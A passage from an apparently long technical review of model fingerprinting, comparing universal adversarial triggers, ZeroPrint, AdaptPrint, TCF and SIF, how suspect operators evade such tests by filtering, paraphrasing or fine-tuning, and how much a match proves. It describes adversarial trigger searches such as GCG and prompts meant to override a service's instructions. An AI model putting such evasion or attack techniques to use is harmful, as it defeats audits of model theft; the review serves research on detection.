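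2. Send every image to the suspect classifier twice, once plain and once with v added, and record the probabilities it returns. The fingerprint is the list [f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(x₁₀₀), f(x₁₀₀ + v)].
3. Feed the fingerprints of the protected and suspect classifiers to an encoder, a neural network that turns each into a point, and measure the cosine similarity of the two points. This is 1 when they lie in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

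Peng and colleagues trained the encoder on five extracted copies of the protected classifier and five independent classifiers. They used contrastive learning, which moves the copies' points towards the protected classifier's and pushes the independent classifiers' points away. To get enough examples, they made 200 versions of each fingerprint by swapping images for close neighbours.

They tested the method on three image collections. The similarities below are averages for each classifier design.

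| Images | Extracted copies | Independent classifiers | AUC | AUC of IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.88–1.00 | 0.00–0.11 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.05–0.30 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.73–0.82 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

IPGuard, an earlier method, uses single images near the decision boundary. Peng and colleagues report that 20 fingerprints are enough to identify a copy with more than 99.99% confidence. At 200 images per fingerprint, this requires sending about 4,000 images to the suspect classifier.

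### Global and local evidence

Their explanation is that an ordinary adversarial example reveals only where the boundary lies near one image, and extraction reproduces the boundary's overall shape but not every local detail. To show this, they tested the copies on points where the protected classifier was exactly tied between two labels, and the copies usually scored one label clearly higher. A universal perturbation has to push many images across the boundary, so it depends on directions that distant parts of the boundary share.

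Two experiments support this account. On Fashion-MNIST, Peng and colleagues computed many universal perturbations for each classifier and compared their main directions. The mismatch with the protected classifier was about a third as large for copies as for independent classifiers. When they replaced the universal perturbation in their test with a separate perturbation of similar size for each image, the encoder separated copies from independent classifiers less cleanly.

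Peng and colleagues describe the perturbations of separately trained classifiers as independent, but this is hard to reconcile with the transfer between networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured. Classifiers of the same images must therefore share some of what a universal perturbation exploits, and the encoder has to learn to discount it.

The comparison also included no copies of any other classifier. All the copies had learned from the protected classifier's answers, and all the independent classifiers from the dataset's own labels, so the encoder may partly have learned to recognise extraction in general rather than copies of the protected classifier in particular.

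A much simpler test might also do as well. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, picked ordinary images that the protected classifier labels wrongly and checked whether the suspect made the same mistakes. On two existing benchmarks, this matched the best published fingerprints. If the protected classifier has accuracy α, the suspect has accuracy α′, and they disagree on a share δ of all images, then on the protected classifier's mistakes they disagree at least

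(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

of the time. Suppose both are 90% accurate and they disagree on 15% of images. A random image distinguishes them 15% of the time, but one that the protected classifier gets wrong does so at least (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 50% of the time. Peng and colleagues did not compare their method with anything this simple, so it's unclear how much the universal perturbation contributes.

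### What does not carry over to text

Texts are discrete and vary in length, while a perturbation for images has a fixed size, as *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out. The 2019 work on text classification avoids both problems by adding the same vector to every token's embedding. But this requires access to the embeddings, so it can't be done through a chat service that accepts only text.

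A trigger made of real tokens works through any chat window, but the owner can't average two such triggers or shrink one to half its size, so they lack the geometry that Peng and colleagues rely on. The tokens can also carry meaning, so a trigger isn't a small change in the way a faint perturbation is. A search for a string that makes a model answer "C" to every question might well find something close to an instruction to answer "C", which most chatbots would follow.

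The outputs differ too, because a CIFAR-10 classifier returns ten probabilities for every image, whereas a chatbot returns free text. Hu and colleagues treat the chatbot as a kind of classifier by looking only at the first token of its answer. Each token in the vocabulary is then a class, and each prompt falls on one side or another of a boundary between tokens. Their method, LLMPrint, places its prompts close to such boundaries, but all the prompts start with the same request, so they cover only a small region and, by Peng and colleagues' reasoning, provide local evidence.

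A simpler solution is to use multiple-choice questions, which give every model the same four classes. The owner would still have to choose the questions, and a trigger's measured effect depends on that choice. An image classifier's training set represents its normal inputs, but there is no agreed sample of what people might ask a chatbot.

### What a trigger profile would measure

Take m triggers t₁, …, t_m, each with its own target answer yⱼ, and n contexts c₁, …, c_n that the searches did not use. For a model M, the average effect of trigger j is

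rⱼ(M) = (1/n) Σ [ p_M(yⱼ | tⱼ, cᵢ) − p_M(yⱼ | cᵢ) ], summed over the contexts i.

The first probability is for the context with the trigger and the second for the context alone. Subtracting the second keeps a model's ordinary fondness for an answer from counting as a response to the trigger. An owner who sees only text would replace the probabilities with the shares of answers that match the target. The profile is the list (r₁, …, r_m), and the simplest way to compare two profiles is by the distance

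√( Σ (rⱼ(M) − rⱼ(M′))² ), summed over the triggers j.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Model | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Trigger 3 | Distance from protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Derived | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Independent | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The differences between the protected and derived models are 0.20, 0.02 and 0.15, which give a Euclidean distance of about 0.25. For the independent model, the differences are 0.65, −0.02 and 0.05, which give a distance of about 0.65.

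Almost all of the independent model's larger distance from the protected model comes from trigger 1. On trigger 3, the independent model is closer to the protected model than the derived one is. Without trigger 1, the distances would be 0.15 for the derived model and 0.05 for the independent one, and the test would identify the wrong model as derived. A profile can therefore seem to cover a broad range of behaviour even when its result depends on one trigger.

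In this example, fine-tuning weakened every response by roughly a quarter but left the proportions almost unchanged. Cosine similarity ignores overall strength, so it would suit this case better than distance. It is above 0.999 for the derived model and 0.78 for the independent one.

With 100 contexts, the test would take 400 queries, 300 with triggers and 100 without. An entry of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish these profiles. But averaging discards information that the owner has already collected. Two models might have identical averages because each gives the target on half of the contexts, even if the halves are different. Peng and colleagues kept the response to each image separate, and an owner could do the same for each context.

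No published study appears to have tested whether context-independent triggers can profile a language model's overall behaviour. The nearest evidence comes from methods that change prompts in other ways.

### Profiles from harmless edits

Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, apply the same changes across many contexts, but the changes are ordinary edits instead of optimised triggers. They made 13 small edits to each of 971 multiple-choice prompts, such as adding a space at the start, writing "(A)" for "A." or inserting "Please answer carefully". For each edit and each of the four answer letters, they recorded

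log(probability after the edit / probability before it),

which gives 13 × 4 = 52 numbers per prompt. To compare two models, they kept the 25 prompts on which both had responded most strongly and computed the cosine similarity of the responses.

The test covered 34 open models. For 22 of them, public records identified the parent model that the developer had fine-tuned or compressed. The method ranked the correct parent first among up to 19 candidates in all 22 cases. The average cosine similarity, converted from the scores that Zeng and colleagues report, was about 0.93 between a model and its parent, 0.57 between other models of the same family and 0.06 between models of different families.

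The figure of 0.06 is encouraging for the trigger proposal because the same edit moved the answer probabilities of models from different families in almost unrelated directions, even though those models probably share much of their training text. The AUC was 1.000 for telling parents from models of other families and 0.897 for telling them from other models of the same family. The second comparison counts a grandparent or a fine-tuned sibling as a wrong answer, but an owner looking for any descendant would want to count some of those as right.

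Other results in the study are less favourable to profiles. Comparing the answer probabilities directly, instead of how they changed, found 19 of the 22 parents, with an AUC of 0.971. With so few cases, the improvement to 22 is not statistically significant. Comparing the changes found all 22 only when 25, 26 or 27 prompts were kept, and found 19 when 100 were kept. Triggers are needed only if their profile does better than plain answers to the same questions.

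The direction of the response clearly mattered. When Zeng and colleagues compared only how strongly the models responded to each prompt, they found 14 parent models. This suggests that a trigger profile should record the effect on all four answers, since two models may switch from their usual answer equally often but to different ones.

The method needs 13,594 queries per model and the probability of every answer letter, which many chat services don't return. When Zeng and colleagues used only the letters the models chose, with the same prompts and edits, they found 14 parents and the AUC fell to 0.857.

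### ZeroPrint

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed ZeroPrint to estimate, from text alone, how a model's answer changes when the question changes slightly. They expected these changes to contain more information about the model's weights than the answer itself does.

Their argument concerns a single unit of a network, Y = f(WX + K), with input X, weight W, constant K and a curved function f. The slope of the output with respect to the input is D = W f′(WX + K). Fisher information measures how precisely someone could estimate W from one observation. If X varies normally around zero with variance σ², and f is close enough to a straight line for a first-order approximation, the two amounts of information satisfy

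I_D(W) ≥ ( c₁² / (2W²c₂²σ²) + 4 ) × I_Y(W),

where c₁ = f′(K) and c₂ = f″(K). The 4 has a simple explanation. Under the approximation, the spread of Y is proportional to W and the spread of D to W². Raising W by 1% therefore widens the spread of Y by 1% and that of D by about 2%, and Fisher information depends on the square of this sensitivity.

The theorem is a weak guide to whole language models, which have billions of weights. It also assumes that the input is random and unknown to the observer, whereas an owner writes the test prompts and therefore knows them.

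In practice, ZeroPrint works in three steps:

1. Take two code-completion prompts and make four variants of each by replacing random words with words of similar meaning.
2. Send each of the ten prompts 20 times. Use a separate model to turn the prompts and answers into embeddings, and average the embeddings of the 20 answers.
3. For each original prompt, fit a matrix J so that (change in answer) ≈ J × (change in prompt). Average the two matrices and correlate the result with the matrix for the other model.

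With embeddings of 768 numbers, J has about 590,000 entries, but each fit uses only four pairs of changes, too few to fully estimate the model's gradient. J is better understood as a compact record of how eight rewordings changed the answers.

On the benchmark of 149 models described earlier, ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.720. This was higher than TRAP's, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, ZeroPrint detected 36.6% of the related ones. It did better in the later comparison by Wu and colleagues, but worse when Zeng and colleagues used it to look for parent models, finding 7 of 22.

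ZeroPrint's rewordings differ from prompt to prompt, so the method does not test anything universal across inputs. Its results do suggest that a limited number of queries is better used on more variants of each prompt than on more prompts. Increasing the variants per prompt from 4 to 14 raised the AUC to 0.778, while varying the number of original prompts from one to five made little difference. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues found an average of 15.6 parents with 3 kinds of edit and 21 with 12 kinds, but using all 971 prompts instead of the best 25 reduced the number from 22 to 19.

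If triggers behave in the same way, an owner would learn more from adding triggers than from adding contexts. That would be inconvenient, because contexts take almost no effort to collect and every trigger needs its own search.

### Question sets and the service's own context

Varied questions without any perturbation can also cover a model's behaviour broadly. *LLMmap* (2024) sends a fixed set of questions, eight by default, and passes the answers to a trained classifier that identifies the model version. It uses questions that different models tend to answer differently, including some that concern safety rules or try to override the service's instructions.

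*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) shows that system prompts can interfere with fixed questions. Its method has another language model write questions on the service's subject and uses the service's answers as test material. For example, it gives each candidate model the first part of an answer, asks it to continue, and compares the continuation with what the service wrote. It also compares answers to the original question and to a follow-up.

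Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 system prompts, for assistants ranging from a museum guide to a database helper. The first column of figures below is for choosing among 27 candidates, with reference answers collected under one general system prompt. The second is for choosing among 12, where LLMmap and ZeroPrint could also use reference answers collected under the other system prompts.

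| Method | Correct model ranked first, 27 candidates | Correct model ranked first, 12 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| AdaptPrint, three questions | 80.6% | 87.0% |

Part of the rise between the columns comes from having fewer candidates. AdaptPrint's rise from 80.6% to 87.0% gives some idea of how much. ZeroPrint gained 30 points, so the varied reference answers probably helped it considerably. A trigger profile would face the same problem, because the system prompt is part of every context. The owner would need to vary the system prompt both when searching for triggers and when measuring the protected model's profile.

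Off-topic questions may not get an answer. A topic filter rejected 133 of 144 combinations of question and service for LLMmap and 112 of 180 for ZeroPrint, but only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 questions. If the filter doesn't reject the trigger itself, triggers could have an advantage, because the owner can attach them to questions that suit the service.

AdaptPrint and LLMmap identify which of several known models a service is running. Li and colleagues did not test whether a fine-tuned descendant still resembles its parent more than it resembles other models.

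### The risk from shared data

A trigger that works in almost any context must exploit a general pattern in the model's behaviour, and such patterns often come from training data that many companies use. The trigger "nobody", for example, exploited a pattern in the SNLI dataset, so a profile made of triggers like it would describe the dataset rather than the model.

Peng and colleagues trained 20 independent classifiers whose training images overlapped with the protected classifier's by 0% to 90%, and found that greater overlap did not make the test less reliable. This is somewhat encouraging, but they checked it only on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and with an encoder already trained to separate independent classifiers from the protected one.

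Liu and colleagues warn of a related confusion in testing whether a model was trained on a particular dataset, because training on a similar one can produce the same telltale answers. Shared components cause a similar problem. In *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) found that methods designed for text confuse models that read both images and text with one another when they are built on the same language model. For example, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B both contain Qwen2. A match between their text profiles would correctly indicate that both descend from Qwen2, but it would not show that either had copied the other.

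Huang and colleagues use reference models to reduce false matches when testing whether one model has learned from another's answers. A model's owner could do the same with triggers, by first testing them on several independent models and dropping any that get similar responses from the protected model. In the invented example, this would remove triggers 2 and 3. The remaining trigger distinguishes the models well, but it doesn't describe overall behaviour by itself. Strict filtering could also favour triggers that depend on fine details of the protected model's weights, which fine-tuning is more likely to change.

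The Llama 2 models would be a demanding test of trigger profiles. ProFLingo's prompts for Llama 2 7B worked better on the separately trained 13B model than on CodeLlama, a heavily retrained descendant of the 7B model. A trigger profile would improve on this if it placed CodeLlama closer to Llama 2 7B than the 13B model is, and if answers to the same questions without triggers did not.

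## Do trigger signatures work when the suspect's operator resists?

An operator who is hiding a copied model can attack its signature deliberately, whereas any damage from ordinary fine-tuning is usually a side effect. The operator controls the weights and the service, so they can inspect every message, refuse some, replace answers or train the model further. If the owner's messages look unlike other users' messages, the operator can single them out without knowing who sent them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues report that a determined operator could defeat existing schemes, including ProFLingo and RoFL, while keeping the model useful to customers.

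The operator's main constraint is commercial, because blocking or altering too many ordinary requests would make the service worse. How well the operator can resist therefore depends largely on how easily it can tell a test prompt from a customer's question.

### How gibberish gives a prompt away

Searches like GCG choose tokens for their effect on the answer, whether or not the tokens make sense together. In *SIF*, a study of vision-language models (which take pictures as well as text), Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026) measured the result by comparing the perplexity of real users' questions with that of two kinds of test prompt.

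| Text | Average perplexity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' questions | 75.7 | 10.2 | 804.5 |
| ProFLingo prompts | 1,261.3 | 1,028.4 | 1,610.6 |
| Instructional fingerprinting (planted phrases) | 2,467.4 | 1,389.5 | 7,195.5 |

Every ProFLingo prompt in this sample had higher perplexity than every real question, so a filter with a single cut-off would separate the two groups perfectly. An honest operator might also use such a filter, because researchers have proposed perplexity checks as a defence against GCG jailbreaks. A service's refusal to answer the owner's prompts is therefore poor evidence of guilt.

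A prompt's perplexity depends on how much text the filter averages over. Suppose a prompt has 20 optimised tokens with an average loss of 9 and 80 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 3. The prompt's average loss is (20 × 9 + 80 × 3) / 100 = 4.2, which gives a perplexity of about 67, lower than the average for real questions in the table. The 20 optimised tokens alone have a perplexity of about 8,100. Wu and colleagues therefore test their prompts both as a whole and in short windows.

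People also overlook a short trigger in a long text. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, found a three-token trigger that cut a fake-news detector's accuracy to 5% on real articles and 16% on fake ones. They asked 78 people to rate the readability of articles from 1 to 10. With the trigger, the average rating fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word articles and rose slightly for 50-word articles.

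### Decoys for a trigger search

Le and colleagues wanted to protect text classifiers against the 2019 search of Wallace and colleagues. Their system, DARCY, doesn't look for odd wording. It plants decoys that the search is likely to find, then watches for them:

1. For each label, choose one or more decoy words, such as "queen gambit" for positive reviews. A good decoy pushes texts far from the other labels.
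2. Add the decoys to some training texts that have a different label, relabel those texts to match the decoy, and train the classifier on them together with the ordinary data.
3. Train a second network to recognise, from the classifier's last layer, whether a text contains a decoy.

The training in step 2 minimises

loss on ordinary texts + γ × loss on texts with decoys,

where γ sets how much the decoys count. Afterwards, "queen gambit" is a very easy way to make the classifier answer "positive", so a search for a positive trigger tends to end there. It may also end on a word with a similar embedding, which is why step 3 uses a network instead of a list of forbidden words.

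Le and colleagues tested DARCY on four datasets with three kinds of classifier. Each cell below gives the share of triggered texts DARCY caught, then the share of clean texts it wrongly flagged, both averaged over the 12 combinations.

| Attacker | One decoy per label | Five decoys per label |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the ordinary search | 95% / 2% | 99% / 3% |
| Skips the 20 best candidates at each step | 46% / 10% | 90% / 5% |

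Using five decoys instead of one usually changed the classifiers' scores on clean text by no more than about a point. Against attackers who knew about the decoys and built an imitation of the detector, a single decoy caught almost nothing, but ten or more per label caught over 98% of attacks. An attacker with access to the real detector could avoid it however many decoys there were, so the detector has to stay secret, even though the method can be published.

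DARCY catches people who search the defended model for triggers. An owner searches the protected model before contacting the suspect service, so decoys an operator later added to a copy would not mislead that search. An owner could also plant decoys before release and look for them in copies, but the decoys would then be a watermark, though they might be a durable one. When Le and colleagues removed half of a classifier's parameters, its performance fell by 30.5% on average, yet the detection AUC still averaged 0.93 on three of the four datasets.

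DARCY's detector uses the classifier's internal state, which an operator with the weights can also examine. Disguising a trigger as fluent text might therefore not hide it, because it could still produce an unusual internal state, though Le and colleagues did not test fluent triggers.

### Triggers made of ordinary phrases

In Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, the search works on whole phrases. A text generator turns a list of random numbers, n, into a phrase, and each step of the search adjusts the numbers:

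n_new = Π(n + η∇L).

L is the classifier's loss on the correct label, ∇L is its gradient with respect to n, and η is the step size. Π pulls the result back if it moves too far from the starting point, since the generator produces poor text when its input is unlike the inputs it was trained on. Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 starting points and kept the phrase with the lowest m₁ + 0.05m₂, where m₁ is the classifier's accuracy under attack and m₂ is GPT-2's average loss per token on the phrase.

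For positive reviews, the search produced "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". The next table shows the classifiers' accuracy when eight-word triggers of each kind are added. The last column gives the drop in accuracy caused by the natural phrase as a share of the drop caused by the 2019 method's trigger.

| Texts tested | No trigger | 2019 method | Natural phrase | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
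| Positive reviews | 89.0% | 15.5% | 27.0% | 84% |
| Negative reviews | 82.6% | 2.9% | 8.6% | 93% |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.5% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 96% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.8% | 23.0% | 26.8% | 93% |

The new phrases lose little effectiveness, but how much more natural they are depends on how naturalness is measured. GPT-2 assigned the SNLI phrases higher probabilities than the real sentences in the dataset, so a filter based on GPT-2 would have no basis for flagging them. But when people were shown one text at a time, they judged 44% of texts with the new phrases to be natural, compared with 23% for the 2019 triggers and 83% for real text. By this measure, the method closed about a third of the gap between the 2019 triggers and real text.

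*Universal Adversarial Triggers* keeps the 2019 search and adds two filters. Candidates must fit a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and the search subtracts 0.00005 times the phrase's GPT-2 perplexity from the classifier loss it tries to raise. This penalty is mild. A perplexity of 20,000 lowers the resulting score by 1, and the difference between ProFLingo's average perplexity and that of real questions would lower it by only 0.06. The grammar filter is probably responsible for screening out many of the phrases that are merely odd.

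The triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4% and on negative reviews from 89% to 12%. The same search without the filters cut both to 9%, so requiring natural text seems to barely weaken the attack. But unlike Song and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues, this study did not ban sentiment words, and one of its triggers is "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A classifier is arguably working correctly when it labels a review containing those words negative, and just adding "bad bad bad" cut accuracy to 38%.

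This is a serious problem for a signature, because such a phrase will probably work on unrelated models too. Song and colleagues optimised phrases without sentiment words on one film-review classifier, and those phrases lowered the accuracy of a separately trained BERT classifier by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Song and colleagues did not report how well the 2019 triggers transferred in the same test, so it isn't clear whether natural wording made transfer worse. Neither study tried to identify a model.

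### Moving the signature into a picture

Zhao and colleagues avoid strange wording by changing the picture that accompanies a question and leaving the question itself alone. An earlier method, PLA, also did this, and its questions had an average perplexity of only 46.7. But PLA's answers made it detectable. When asked to describe a picture of a skier, the model would reply "CVPR conference", the name of a research meeting.

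With SIF, the answer describes the picture properly but uses certain words slightly too often. The method borrows this idea from text watermarks:

1. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, one of which is favoured.
2. The protected model describes a picture while a program boosts the favoured words. This gives a sample answer.
3. A search changes the picture, by at most 16 out of 255 for any pixel value, until the model tends to give such an answer without the boost.

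The search minimises an equal mix of two losses. One falls as the model gives more probability to favoured words among its 50 most likely next tokens, and the other falls as the sample answer becomes more probable. SIF never changes the model's weights, so it is a signature even though it uses watermark statistics.

To check an answer of T tokens, the owner counts the favoured ones, G, and computes

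z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

If 65 of 100 tokens are favoured, z = (65 − 50) / 5 = 3. If tokens were independent, a score that high would occur by chance about once in 700 answers. Tokens in real text aren't independent, so Zhao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each picture, equal to the highest score that any of several unrelated models reached on it. This guarantees no false matches among those models, but it doesn't show how often a new unrelated model would match.

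The test ran 200 pairs of pictures and questions against a filter that looks for abnormal questions and answers and withholds the copy's reply to them.

| Method | Hit rate under the filter, LLaVA-1.5 7B | Hit rate under the filter, Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ProFLingo | 0 | 0 |
| PLA | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| SIF | 0.86 | 0.85 |

GPT-4.1, instructed to flag only clear cases, flagged 4% of SIF's exchanges and 86% of PLA's as suspicious. Making the exchanges look less suspicious did not make SIF's signature more fragile under fine-tuning. Across twelve fine-tuned models, SIF's hit rate ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 and was higher than ProFLingo's on every one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning quickly corrects answers that have nothing to do with the picture but is less likely to change sensible ones.

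Changes to the picture damage this kind of signature most. Saving the picture as a JPEG cut SIF's hit rate on LLaVA to 0.18, and resizing it cut the rate to 0.23. PLA's rate fell to 0 in both cases. Many services routinely compress or resize uploaded pictures, so an operator could erase most of the signature without trying. Paraphrasing the answers did much less damage, leaving a hit rate of 0.78.

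A text-only model takes no images, so there are no pixels to adjust invisibly. An owner who can mark the model before release has other options, such as planting a watermark. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that one such watermark kept a success rate of 1.0 on three language models when an adversary paraphrased their output.

### Spreading the strange tokens out

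For text signatures, researchers have mostly tried to hide the optimised tokens rather than replace them. In *SRAF* (2025), Xu and colleagues put the tokens inside Markdown tables, and they report that this brings the prompt's perplexity close to that of natural language. This may be because disconnected words are normal in a table.

Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice method, TCF, distributes the prefix's tokens over four or eight places in the question and introduces each fragment with an ordinary phrase. One chemistry question about the colours of minerals contains the lines "note this clue: pur" and "focus on this cue: umber". The question, the four options and the scoring stay the same.

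Of the methods Wu and colleagues compared, the split prompts had the lowest perplexity and kept the highest AUC. A person would still find these prompts odd, and a language model acting as a judge might too. Wu and colleagues did not run a test like the one with GPT-4.1, so their results show that the prompts can pass a perplexity filter, but not that they look like normal questions.

They also had three small language models paraphrase the prompts before the suspect model answered. This weakened every method, as expected when a signature depends on exact tokens, but TCF still had the highest AUC with all three paraphrasers.

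### When some of the prompts leak

TCF assumes that the operator doesn't know the test prompts in advance. Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the operator knows half of them. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to give its normal answers to those prompts, mixing in ordinary questions to keep the copy useful.

After enough training, the hit rate on exposed prompts fell to zero. The hit rate on unexposed prompts stayed much higher, especially when their tokens were spread out. Wu and colleagues explain the difference using the margin, which here means the model's score for the target letter minus its highest score for any other letter. When the margin drops to zero or below, the target is no longer the model's first choice.

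| Placement of the optimised tokens | Lowest hit rate on unexposed prompts | Unexposed cases in which the margin fell to zero or below | Average margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | not stated | 39.7% | 0.15 |
| Four places | 0.70 | 17.7% | 0.85 |
| Eight places | 0.80 | 16.7% | 0.80 |

With ten prompts still secret, a hit rate of 0.70 means that seven of them work. One plausible reason splitting helps is that prompts with a block of gibberish at the front share a pattern, so a model that learns to ignore the block in ten prompts may ignore it in the other ten too. The split prompts are more varied, and Wu and colleagues found that the embeddings of these prompts form several small clusters instead of one. Splitting the gibberish across four places worked about as well as splitting it across eight, which gave a better hit rate but a smaller margin.

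The experiment covers one kind of leak and one light form of fine-tuning. It doesn't test an operator who knows the method and trains against triggers in general. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* provides some evidence from a film-review classifier that was repeatedly retrained on newly found triggers. After 100 rounds, its accuracy on negative reviews under attack had risen from 3% to 49%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 12%.) Training against many triggers can therefore give some protection against new ones, although the attack still misled the classifier about half the time.

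### What the owner can protect

Wu and colleagues advise owners to make a new private set of prompts for any real audit and never to reuse the ones published with their paper. On Qwen3 1.7B Base, each prompt took only about 20 minutes to make, so a set of 20 takes less than seven hours. Making prompts for larger models would take longer.

However, using the prompts exposes them. The operator can record every prompt the owner sends, and the owner may later have to disclose them as evidence. The leakage test suggests making more prompts than one test needs and holding some back as a precaution. Wu and colleagues similarly propose drawing a different subset from a larger pool for each test.

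Keeping the prompts secret or generating new ones doesn't help against a filter that recognises them by their appearance, because a new string of gibberish is as conspicuous as the old one. Naturally worded prompts get past that filter, but they can't protect a signature from an operator who rewrites every message or recompresses every picture, since the operator can do this without detecting the test. In text, natural wording also brings back the risk that a phrase works on unrelated models because of what it means.

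An operator can escape detection by blocking only some of the prompts. Models derived from Mistral 7B had an average TCF hit rate of 0.43, and the highest rate among the independent models with published scores was 0.20. TCF counts a refusal as a miss, so a filter that stopped 40% of the prompts would lower the average to 0.43 × 0.6, or about 0.26. With only 20 prompts, that is too close to 0.20 to support an accusation. Owners could report refusals separately and calculate the hit rate from the answered prompts, but they would then have fewer answers.

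Resistance of this kind lowers a copy's score but doesn't make an independent model more likely to match. A high hit rate on secret prompts is therefore still evidence of copying even if the operator tried to hide it, but a low hit rate can't rule out copying if the operator was able to filter the test.

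## What would a match prove about ownership?

An owner who accuses a rival of stealing a model makes four separate claims:

- The suspect model gives the recorded answers to the owner's prompts.
- The suspect model's weights come from the protected model.
- Whoever copied the weights broke a licence or had no right to them.
- The accuser owns the protected model.

A trigger test gives direct evidence only about whether two models' answers match and whether the models share weights. Even matching answers don't prove shared weights, because a model trained on another's answers without sharing its weights may also match, as TCF's distillation experiment suggested.

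Xu and colleagues note that some open licences allow only non-commercial use or require credit to the developer. The hit rate would be the same whether or not a company kept to those terms, so documents are needed to show whether the copying broke a licence.

A match can't establish ownership, since anyone with the weights can search for prompts that produce one. A thief could optimise prompts on a stolen copy, get a high hit rate from the real developer's service and accuse the developer of theft. The match would be genuine, but it wouldn't show who had the model first.

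### How much are twelve hits worth?

In the scores that Wu and colleagues published for Qwen3 1.7B Base, derived models gave the recorded answer to 67% of TCF's prompts on average and independent models to 31%. Suppose that a suspect model gives it to 12 of 20. If each prompt is a separate trial, the probability of exactly 12 hits is

C(20, 12) × 0.67¹² × 0.33⁸ ≈ 14.5% for a derived model, and

C(20, 12) × 0.31¹² × 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.51% for an independent one,

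where C(20, 12) is the number of ways to choose 12 prompts out of 20. The result is about 28 times as likely if the model is derived. This number is the likelihood ratio.

A model that scores 12 may still be more likely to be independent than derived. Suppose the owner tests all 10,000 services on the market, and 100 of them run derived models. Of those 100, 14 or 15 would score 12, but so would about 50 of the 9,900 independent services, so only about 22% of the services with this score would be running derived models. The probability is higher for a service that the owner already had good reason to suspect.

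| Hits out of 20 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of descent if 1 suspect in 100 is derived | If 1 in 2 is derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.07% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4% | 58% |
| 12 | 28 | 22% | 97% |
| 14 | 580 | 85% | 99.8% |

These figures are approximate. Using the unrounded averages, 0.6731 and 0.3143, lowers the ratio for 12 hits to 25 and the probability of descent from 22% to 20%. A bigger problem is that derived models have different hit rates. Their scores ranged from 8 to 20, and four of the 13 scored 8, which the formula treats as evidence of independence. If we take each derived model's measured rate as its true rate, the average probability of 12 hits is 4.3% instead of 14.5%. The likelihood ratio then drops to about 8, and the probability of descent to about 8% if 1 suspect in 100 is derived.

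### How many prompts would be enough?

Wu and colleagues also give a limit on the error rate. Let α_D be the lowest expected hit rate of a derived model and α_I the highest expected hit rate of an independent one. If the owner sets the threshold halfway between them and uses n prompts, the probability of missing a derived model and the probability of wrongly flagging an independent one are each at most

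exp(−n(α_D − α_I)² / 2).

If we use the measured averages instead of these limits, the gap is 0.359. The bound is then about 0.28 for 20 prompts, and the owner needs 72 prompts to reduce it to 0.01.

The bound is conservative. If the prompts were separate trials at exactly these rates, a threshold of 10 hits would wrongly flag about 6% of independent models and miss about 3% of derived ones. But using an average in place of a lower limit is optimistic, because a derived model's rate can fall below the average. For a derived model with a true rate of 0.40, the gap shrinks to about 0.09, and the bound requires more than 1,100 prompts.

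Both calculations also treat the prompts as independent. Wu and colleagues warn that prompts made from the same model, template and dataset can be correlated, and recommend using an effective number of prompts. A standard approximation is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of prompts and ρ is the average correlation between two prompts. With a correlation of only 0.1, 20 prompts are equivalent to about 7 independent ones, and 12 hits would then favour descent by roughly 3 to 1.

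The published scores suggest some dependence between trials. All seven independent models scored 6 or 7, but separate trials at 31% would typically vary by about two hits either way. If the trials were separate, the chance of seven scores that close to the average would be less than 1 in 1,000. Perhaps the same few prompts work on nearly every model, or models tend to output the same letter when a prompt disrupts them.

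Multiple-choice answers increase the number of prompts needed, because one hit on a TCF prompt multiplies the odds of descent by only about 2.2 (0.67 / 0.31). One hit on a TRAP prompt, which has a four-digit target, multiplies the odds by about 480, even with the lowest reported hit rate (95.2%) and the highest reported false positive rate (0.20%). However, TRAP's advantage applies mainly to exact copies.

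A threshold chosen after the test makes the evidence look better than it is. On Qwen3 1.7B Base, a cut-off of 8 hits perfectly separates derived models from independent ones, but a tester can only know this after seeing the scores. The halfway threshold would have missed the four derived models that scored 8. Wu and colleagues say owners should register the threshold before the test and, where possible, calibrate it on independent models outside the test.

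Seven independent models are also too few to show that false positives are rare. If a threshold wrongly flagged 35% of all independent models, all seven would still pass about 5% of the time, since 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05. To rule out a false positive rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tester would need to check about 300 independent models and find no false matches.

### Can an accuser manufacture a match?

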